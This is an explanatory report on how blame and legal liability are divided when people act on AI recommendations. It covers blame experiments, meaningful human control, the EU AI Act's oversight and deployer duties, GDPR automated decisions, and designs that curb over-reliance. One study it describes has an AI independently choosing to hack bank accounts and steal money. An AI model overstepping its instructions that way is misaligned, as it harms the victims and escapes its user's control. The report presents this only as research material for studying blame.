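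The participants only imagined working at a bank and had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility. A real loan officer who might lose her job could be quicker to blame the software. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the concern that doctors may feel less accountable when they share a decision with developers, a hospital and an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies (commit publicly to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data). Chance is unlikely to explain an effect found in all four studies, but the studies all used the same industry and nearly the same story.

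The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the two teammates, so they could not blame the manager who set up the team or the company that developed the AI.

### When the AI chooses the method

If people blame whoever seems free to choose, they should blame the AI more when it has more freedom. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this with a story about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts and steals money. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

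| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame shifted to the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal too made almost no difference. These results fit Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation, but the user also orders a crime in the first version and makes a harmless request in the second. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and that blaming one reduced the blame on the other. The user in the second version may therefore get less blame because the request was harmless, rather than because the AI was free to choose the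 method.

However, people don't always judge humans and machines alike. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants saw a human as more of a cause of the theft than an AI that had done the same thing. How people perceive the AI's mind may also matter, although it did not explain the results of the loan studies. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who see an AI as having a mind blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

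When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. They also saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. How much people blame an operator may therefore depend on whom else they hear about. Readers of an accident report that covers only the control room could blame the operator more than if the report also described how engineers designed the AI system.

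The operator at the chemical plant is in a slightly different position from the user in any of the three versions in the table. The AI chooses the feed cut, as it chooses the hacking in the second version, but the operator sees and approves the proposal before it takes effect.

### The power to step in

Much of the earlier research on shared control concerned cars. In 2020, Edmond Awad and others studied whom people blame when a human driver and an automated car both make mistakes. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra cite that study in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) as evidence that people find humans more blameworthy than machines. But Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the humans less than the systems, so the type of technology alone doesn't determine whom people blame.

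It may matter more whether the human could have taken over. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if she could have taken control. ACSH's article on this research, *The Illusion of Control*, describes a survey in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that mistakenly injured a child. Some versions of the car had an override, which made people more likely to see the human as a cause of the injury and to think about what she could have done differently. Both were associated with more blame.

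Under a veto design, people may blame the operator for a mistaken feed cut that she let through, because she could have stopped it. The blame would be fair if she saw the countdown and ignored it, but not if another alarm kept her busy. A stop button that operators rarely have time to use would give their employer someone to blame but little other benefit.

### Following advice and defying it

In the loan studies, participants didn't know what the AI had advised or whether the human had agreed, whereas the log at the chemical plant would show both. Leib and colleagues used choices that affected real payments to test how much this information matters.

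In one experiment, 60 people chose between two ways of sharing money with a charity. The selfish option gave them 100 points and the charity nothing, while the generous option gave them 60 and the charity 40. Some first read advice to choose one of the options, written by either a person or the AI model GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these decisions. They knew which option the advice recommended and whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it, but did not read the advice itself.

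The judges rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (the person who made the choice was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), with 50 meaning that both were equally responsible.

| Choice | Followed human advice | Followed AI advice | Defied human advice | Defied AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 37.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Selfish | 37.8 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 16.6 |

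All the scores are below 50, so on average the judges held the person who chose more responsible than the adviser. When the person followed the advice instead of defying it, the judges shifted 17 to 22 points of responsibility to the adviser. Whether the adviser was human or AI made much less difference. People who followed an AI were held 2.0 to 2.6 points more responsible than those who followed a human. For people who defied the advice, the difference was less than one point and could be due to chance. Leib and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

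The judges could also spend up to 20 of their 70 points to punish the person who had made the choice, who lost three points for each one spent. On average, they spent 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice and 4.3 when the person had followed selfish advice, whether from a human or an AI. When the person had gone against generous advice, they spent 6.2 points if a human had written it and 6.0 if an AI had, a difference that could be due to chance.

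Judges therefore punished people more for the same selfish choice if they had defied advice than if they had followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes an extra penalty of this kind, *D*, for a mistake made against a recommendation. But someone who keeps all the money after reading advice to share it may also seem more deliberately selfish, so part of the punishment could be for her motive. That explanation does not work for generous choices, since giving to charity against selfish advice shows a better motive, if anything. Judges still spent about half a point more on punishing people who did this than on punishing those who had followed generous advice, which suggests a small penalty for defiance itself.

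These people knew exactly what each option would do, while an operator has to act on advice that may be wrong. A medical experiment comes closer to the operator's situation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) varied whether a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation before a patient came to harm. Mock jurors found it less reasonable to reject advice that matched standard care than to accept it. They rated reasonableness rather than blame, but an operator may well be right to expect more criticism for a failed override than for a failed acceptance.

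### Meaningful human control

These experiments don't establish whom people should blame. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system, so that someone can properly answer for what it does. The NATO conditions described earlier concern the person using a system, but the philosophers' account also covers its designers and the organization around it.

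They propose two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, such as a danger to someone nearby. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose the operator at the chemical plant accepts a 10% feed cut two seconds after it appears. Her speed alone does not determine whether the plant meets the tracking condition. If the sensors are working and the AI would have recommended something else had the reactor been cool, the plant is responding to the danger of overheating, even though she barely looked. The plant does not track the real danger if a broken sensor produced the recommendation and she would have accepted it whatever the second thermometer showed. The second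 coolant pump also has no effect on the decision if the AI has no data on repairs and two seconds is too short for her to think of the pump.

Responsibility can come from an earlier decision, so the tracing condition doesn't require the operator to think carefully about every click. A drunk driver, for example, can be responsible even when he can no longer control his car, because he chose to drink before driving. If the operator studied the system's record and decided that its advice didn't need checking during steady running, the feed cut can be traced to a decision she understood. If she had no training and accepted quickly because her manager expected four hundred approvals a month, the cut can't be traced to her in this way. It may trace to the manager, if he understood that his target would leave no time for checks. If no engineer or manager understood this either, the plant fails the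 tracing condition, even though a person approved every cut.

An important objection is that these conditions don't close the responsibility gap, because they require a responsible person without ensuring that one exists. If nobody can predict what a learning system will do, even a careful engineer may not understand it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

A defender of the account can reply that the conditions apply before anyone uses the system. If nobody understands it well enough, the plant should not use it to control a reactor, and a manager who approves it anyway is responsible for that decision. She doesn't have to foresee the particular error, as long as she knew, or should have known, that nobody could catch errors of that kind. This reply is convincing when the lack of understanding was obvious beforehand, but less so when everyone had good reason to think they understood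 the system and were wrong. In that case, it may be right to blame nobody, though someone may still have a duty to explain the accident or pay for the harm.

Measuring whether a system meets the conditions is also difficult. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) developed a method, with the help of experts, that assesses traceability using objective and subjective indicators. He then used it to study morally sensitive decisions made by people working with AI agents. The results suggest that people prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and that they take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains the possible consequences.

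The screen at the chemical plant could warn the operator that leaving the feed alone might cause a relief valve to release hot vapour near a technician. The warning might make the operator take the decision more seriously, and she could then call the technician away or open the cooling valve. But if she has only two seconds to respond, the warning may just make her more willing to accept blame for an accident she could not have prevented.

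## What the law requires of the operator, and who is liable

The warning about the relief valve could also serve in court as evidence that the operator knew of the danger. Before an accident, the law gives developers and employers duties concerning AI recommendations, such as training the person who makes the final decision. After an accident, liability rules determine who must compensate the people who were hurt. A hospital can break a duty without injuring a patient, and it may have to pay for an injury even if it met all of its duties.

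### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI systems as "high-risk", including systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". It uses "operators" to mean organisations such as these, not the individual working with the system.

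The articles of the Act that matter most to that person are *Article 14*, on human oversight, and *Article 26*, on the duties of deployers. Both are in the European Commission's online edition.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely.

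The list doesn't include modifying a recommendation, so a screen that offers only "Execute" and "Reject" might be enough to satisfy Article 14.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers.

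Together, the articles cover most of what an operator needs for effective control.

| What the operator needs | The developer's duty (Article 14) | The employer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Let her understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Make sure the input data are relevant and representative, where the employer controls them |
| Skill | Enable her to stay aware of automation bias | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
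| Means | Let her override an output and stop the system | Give her the necessary authority and support |
| Time | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |

A regulator could still object to a veto window that is too short, because an operator without time to respond can hardly oversee a system effectively. But a developer who checks Article 14 item by item could easily miss this problem.

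Neither article imposes a duty on the operator herself. The AI Act addresses the firms that build the system and those that put her in charge of it. A doctor or technician may still have duties under her contract, the rules of her profession or the general law of negligence.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

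| System | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply to that type of system, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore keep using a loan system from 2027 for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

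A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems. Firms originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since the amendment they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

The amendment also affects which systems count as high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The lawmakers explain that a system has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only optimises performance or automates a task. The same feed-cut software might therefore have a safety function if its developer sells it to prevent overheating, but not if the purpose is to save raw material. Operators may come to rely on it for safety in either case.

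### Whether anyone can enforce awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name one, and they found no explanation for the choice in the Act's history.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong firm, or at least to too few firms. Article 14 makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs where people use the system. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls workload, training and the working environment, all of which can contribute to the bias. They think Article 26 can be read as giving employers a similar duty, since people can hardly be competent to oversee a system if they don't know about a danger that the Act mentions. This is their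 interpretation, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that developers will think they can fulfil the duty by adding a notice to the instructions. The trial in Pakistan supports this worry, because flawed advice misled even physicians with AI training. They therefore argue that the law should require measures that actually make the bias less likely.

It would be hard to prove that a firm had failed. If a patient complains that a doctor accepted wrong advice because of automation bias, one decision can't prove it, because the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. When the pathologists described earlier gave a diagnosis that matched an AI error, they had usually made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would need to study many decisions, or run an experiment that recreated the doctor's working conditions, which would usually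 cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the training, the instructions and the timing of decisions.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In one example from researchers, the developer of a hiring system treats results as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the developer's test. But a recruiter might reasonably consider it fair, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the recruiter accepts the list, nobody can show that she over-relied on the system without first settling whether the list was unfair.

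The duty could also lead operators to reject good advice, because a developer that fears a fine for automation bias might design its system to express too much doubt. This would protect the developer, but the extra errors would harm the employer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error because it at least leaves the decision with a person.

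### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already limits how organisations can use automated decisions. It covers the processing of personal data, so it applies to a loan application but not to a feed cut. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented. The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

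The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* of December 2023. The case is known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer had failed to get credit because of his SCHUFA score. He asked for information about how the agency had calculated it and wanted his data erased. A German court then asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could count as an automated decision, even though the lender had turned the man down.

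The CJEU ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, from the legal news service Law360, explains that the Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, an agency and a bank could divide the work so that Article 22 applied to neither.

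The ruling also strengthened the protection. According to the law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

The CJEU's reasoning resembles Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, since a bank employee adds almost nothing to a decision that the score already predicts. It has the same weakness, because it can't easily distinguish an employee who investigates low scores and agrees with them from one who never investigates. The ruling doesn't set a percentage of agreement above which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The CJEU also relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out. In another case, the evidence about what employees do with a score might differ.

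How far the ruling extends to other recommendations is uncertain. The Court's worry about a gap between two organisations applies less to a hospital that runs its own AI system, because the hospital has no separate agency to shift responsibility to. But a patient could argue that a doctor who follows the system in almost every case is in the same position as the bank employee. The outcome may depend on whether the hospital can show what its doctors considered besides the recommendation.

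EU lawmakers may also change the rules. They are negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, and the law firm Freshfields wrote in July 2026 that agreement was expected in the first half of 2027.

### What "meaningful" involvement means

Many governments require a person to take part in important automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws and official guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful". The examples below come from that survey and describe the rules at that time.

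| Source | What it required |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office, guidance of 2020 | Meaningful human input; "rubber-stamping" a decision did not take it outside Article 22 |
| Canada, directive on automated decisions by federal agencies | For decisions with a high impact, points at which a person intervenes, and a final decision by a person |
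| Washington State, law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of government decisions with a high impact |

The UK guidance was stricter than a literal reading of "solely", because a person's approval counted only if she had really considered the case. None of the documents that used "meaningful" defined it precisely. Green found that they generally called for the person to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

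Under some of the guidance, a decision could also count as fully automated if people agreed with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test, because people might agree more often with a better algorithm, and an agency could pass by having staff override recommendations at random.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that these policies ask people to do something they usually can't. Studies show that people accept bad recommendations, override good ones and remain prone to automation bias after training. Explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

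Overseeing an algorithm can also be harder than doing the original job. Agencies typically buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green argues that requiring people to catch a system's errors makes matters worse if they can't do it. The requirement reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, and it shifts responsibility from the officials who bought the system to the staff who use it.

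Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the program may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its accuracy and fairness.

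In the court's defense, a score could be useful even if it confirmed most sentences, as long as it led judges to reconsider the few cases that needed it. But the court had no evidence that it would.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how responsibility can shift. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed the police for misusing it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but others decided to give him such an unreliable system.

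Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead of relying on individual operators. An agency would first have to write a report justifying the use of an algorithm for the decision. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so, first from cheap experiments with members of the public and then from tests with its own staff. It would have to publish the report and could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already had a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which required the city council to approve each use.

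His proposal also includes a guide to when algorithms should be used. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, whether an algorithm should play a part depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
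| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

The case of the milk containers at the Israeli dairy belongs in the bottom left corner. The sensors were almost always right and the decision needed no discretion, so having an operator mainly gave his managers someone to blame.

This guide is weak in that it rates the algorithm but not the people who would decide without it. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than a simple algorithm that made plenty of mistakes, so an agency that rejects a mediocre algorithm may be left with something worse. Green is also too pessimistic about what people can do with an algorithm's help. The child protection workers in the later trial by Grimon and Mills used their discretion well. But this supports his demand for evidence, because nobody could have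 known from the workers' formal authority alone that they would use their discretion better than the judges had.

Public approval could also create the false security that Green wants to avoid. Once a council has approved an algorithm, officials can point to the vote when the algorithm causes harm. His plan would reduce this danger by requiring the agency to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

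### Three kinds of human involvement

The word "meaningful" might be easier to apply if the law distinguished between ways of involving a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classification based on computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute.

One account of human involvement treats an AI system as a machine that can pause and put a question to an outside source, called an oracle, which in this case is a person. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of final results. Stopping the machine doesn't count as a result here. The number of real questions determines the kind of involvement.

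| Kind of involvement | Real questions | Mathematical counterpart | Example at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | The operator can let a 10% cut go ahead or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the final result | Many-one reduction | The AI lists several possible cuts and she chooses one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Turing reduction | The AI asks whether any equipment is due back from repair, recalculates, and asks about other options |

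Asking a person a series of questions can be much more practical than giving her one choice at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million options, far too many to read in a list. The questions also show her which facts the system is using and let her add private information, such as the repair of the coolant pump.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring doesn't meet the standard of "meaningful" or "effective" oversight in the GDPR and the AI Act. They say current law focuses on the endpoint and should encourage involved interaction. They interpret SCHUFA as a case where an endpoint action had declined into trivial monitoring, and think a more interactive process could have prevented this.

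The term "trivial" understates what a person can achieve by refusing. An operator who stops a needless feed cut preserves the plant's output, but stopping a necessary one may let the reactor overheat. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a system can be crucial for safety, but under their definition a stop produces no result. A law based on that definition might undervalue an effective veto.

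Dietvorst and colleagues' results on freely adjustable forecasts showed that more involvement doesn't guarantee better decisions. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long interactions cause problems such as fatigue and biases that build up over many answers. They have not tested whether greater involvement reduces harm.

Chiodo and colleagues also identify a trade-off that they call unavoidable. If the operator answers twenty questions, an investigator can see more of how the AI reached its recommendation, but it is harder to tell which answer led to the accident. If she only presses an "Execute" button, her contribution is clear but the AI's reasoning is hard to see. A company could reduce the trade-off by keeping the exact version of the software and running it again with one answer changed. However, changing the answer to the third question might change all the questions after it, so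 the comparison would not isolate the effect of that one answer.

They warn that the person can become a scapegoat under any of these arrangements, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. The AI Act and the GDPR reduce this danger by making companies responsible for the design, whether or not the person makes a mistake. But courts still have to consider what the person did if someone who was injured sues for negligence.

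### One patient, four outcomes

Suppose a man comes to hospital with chest pain. An AI system concludes that he has a blood clot in his lung and recommends a blood thinner. The drug could save his life if he has a clot, but it could kill him if he has a bleeding ulcer instead. The doctor can give the drug or withhold it.

| | Doctor accepts and gives the drug | Doctor rejects and withholds it |
|---|---|---|
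| Advice was right: he has a clot | He recovers | The clot injures him |
| Advice was wrong: he has an ulcer | He bleeds heavily | The drug does him no harm |

In English and American law, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this caused an injury. A claim is likely only when the doctor accepts bad advice or rejects good advice, because otherwise the decision doesn't injure the patient. A doctor who accepts good advice without reading it, or rejects bad advice on a whim, may therefore never have to explain herself in court.

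Whether the doctor was negligent in accepting wrong advice depends mainly on whether a careful doctor would have noticed the problem. If the patient's file mentioned the ulcer and she never opened it, the AI's recommendation is a weak excuse. If nothing in the file or the examination suggested an ulcer, she may have acted reasonably even though the advice was wrong and the treatment harmed him.

If she rejects correct advice, the recommendation may become evidence against her. The patient's lawyer can produce a log showing that the system flagged the clot and that she clicked "Reject", whereas without the AI the lawyer would have to argue that she should have suspected a clot. She still has a defence if she had a good reason, such as signs of bleeding that turned out to have another cause. A note of that reason written at the time would help her more than an explanation two years later.

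A clinician who modifies a recommendation is in a less predictable legal position. If she gives half the recommended dose and the clot injures the patient, she can't say that she followed the system, and she may not have followed ordinary practice either, so she would have to defend the half dose as her own decision. The patient would also have to show that the full dose would have prevented the injury.

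The log matters in all these cases, but it may be deleted too soon. Article 26 will require employers to keep logs for at least six months unless other laws set a different period, while patients often have years to sue. A hospital that deletes its logs early may lose the evidence that its doctor had a good reason to disagree with the AI.

Courts will probably consider more than whether the advice proved right. They may also ask whether it matched ordinary medical practice, since that is a common guide to reasonable care. The mock jurors in Tacconelli and colleagues' study judged doctors who rejected standard advice more harshly, although real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

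### When the hospital or the developer pays

The patient may be able to recover the money from the hospital instead of the doctor, because employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance if it gave the doctor forty patients in one shift and no training on the system. Once Article 26 applies, a patient's lawyer might use its requirements for competence, training and support as a measure of what a careful hospital would do. This is a prediction about how courts could use the Act, which regulators enforce through fines and orders.

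The patient might sue the developer for designing the system badly, testing it too little or failing to warn hospitals that it often mistakes ulcers for clots. The developer could reply that the system only advises and that the doctor should have checked its recommendation. This defence is stronger if the screen showed the facts behind the recommendation, and weaker if the doctor had no practical way to check them. Contracts may also shift the cost between the hospital and the developer.

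A crash in March 2018 shows how far an operator can bear the consequences of a system's faults. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. A person at the wheel was supposed to take over if something went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues use the official accident report to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
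|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the pedestrian but went on to misclassify her |
| 1.5 seconds | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car warned the driver |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

The driver was held criminally liable, but Uber was not. The driver should have been watching the road, and an attentive driver might have braked in time. But the warning came far too late for anyone who depended on it, and the driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software had no category for a person crossing outside a marked crossing, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

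That case concerned a crime, *Loomis* concerned a sentence and SCHUFA concerned data protection, so none of them settles how a civil court should divide the cost of an accident. Chiodo and colleagues use British asbestos cases to suggest how courts might approach the problem. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma in the same year, so that a worker could recover the full amount from any one of the employers.

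A court could divide liability for an accident with an AI system in either of two ways. Under the first, if it held the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 20%, each would pay only that share. Under the second, the patient could claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then try to recover part of it from the others. The second approach protects the patient better if the developer has gone bankrupt.

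One weakness of the asbestos comparison is that a court can estimate exposure from how long someone worked for each employer, but has no similar measure for a doctor and an AI system. At the dairy, different measures of the same operator's responsibility gave results from zero to one. Chiodo and colleagues offer the asbestos cases as inspiration, and a court would still have to decide what to measure before dividing responsibility.

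### How fear of liability can change the decision

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may choose the option that is easier to defend instead of the one that is better for the patient. Whether this makes her accept the AI's advice more or less often depends on whether she is more likely to be sued for wrongly following it or for wrongly rejecting it.

Let *q* be the probability that the advice is wrong. Let *a* be the chance that she is held liable if she accepts wrong advice, and *r* the chance that she is held liable if she rejects right advice. Suppose that both mistakes would injure the patient equally badly and lead to equal damages. Her risk of liability is *qa* if she accepts and (1 − *q*)*r* if she rejects, so accepting is safer for her if

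*q* < *r*/(*a* + *r*)

The patient is better off if she accepts whenever *q* is below 50%. With invented values for *a* and *r*, her interest can differ a good deal from his.

| Chance of liability after accepting wrong advice (*a*) | Chance of liability after rejecting right advice (*r*) | Accepting is safer for her if the chance that the advice is wrong is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
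| 30% | 60% | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |

In the second row, she has a reason to follow advice she thinks is probably wrong, and in the third she has a reason to reject advice she thinks is probably right. As in the earlier calculation for the feed cut, her incentive depends on whether she fares worse after one mistake than after the other, not on how severe the law is overall.

The mock jurors' ratings suggest that the second row may describe conventional advice. Albright found that Kentucky judges granted more lenient bail once the law recommended it, which also fits a fear of blame, although the judges were not worried about paying damages. Unusual advice may have the opposite effect. If a court compares the doctor's treatment with what other doctors ordinarily do, she takes a risk by accepting a recommendation few of them would have made.

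Both tendencies could waste useful information that the doctor or the AI has. Suppose the AI recommends the standard drug, but the doctor has just learned from the patient's wife that he vomited blood that morning. She has good reason to override the AI, but rejecting standard advice looks risky for her own position. With another patient, the AI might find a pattern in thousands of records that justifies an unusual dose, and she might refuse it because she could not defend it in court. If the hospital paid for both kinds of mistake and disciplined her no more severely for one than the other, she would have less reason to consider her own legal and professional risk in either case.

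## Designing the point at which the operator decides

Equal penalties for both kinds of mistake would remove one reason for the doctor to put protecting herself ahead of her patient's interests, but they would not give her more time with the patient's file or show her what the AI had overlooked. Those things depend on how developers and employers set up the decision. Most of their choices have drawbacks, and in some situations the best choice is to give the operator less authority.

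### Judging before seeing the advice

The screen at the chemical plant could hide the AI's recommendation until the operator has entered her own decision. She would look at the temperature trend, type "cut 5%" and only then learn that the AI recommends 10%. She can't copy the AI's recommendation in her first answer, and the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. But the extra step takes time with every recommendation, including the hundreds she could safely have accepted.

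Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others that interrupt a quick decision. They call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

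| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that, when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing designs, a loss nearly as large as the gain when the AI was wrong. A forcing design is therefore most useful where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

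The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a plain delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from them. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that experiment, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

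Having the person judge first may even do harm when time is short. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports early results from a study in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. In one arrangement, the AI marked the objects and the person checked its marks. In the other, the person judged first, and the AI prompted them to look again if its result differed.

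| Time limit | Errors when the AI went first | Errors when the person went first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 18% | 30% |

More than half of the errors in the person-first arrangement were what the paper calls incorrect corrections by the AI, so the fault may lie in how the system combined the two answers rather than in their order. Puzzlingly, the error rate for people working alone rose from 15% when they had 8 seconds to 38% when they had 10. The study is a reason not to assume that judging first always helps, but it supports little beyond that.

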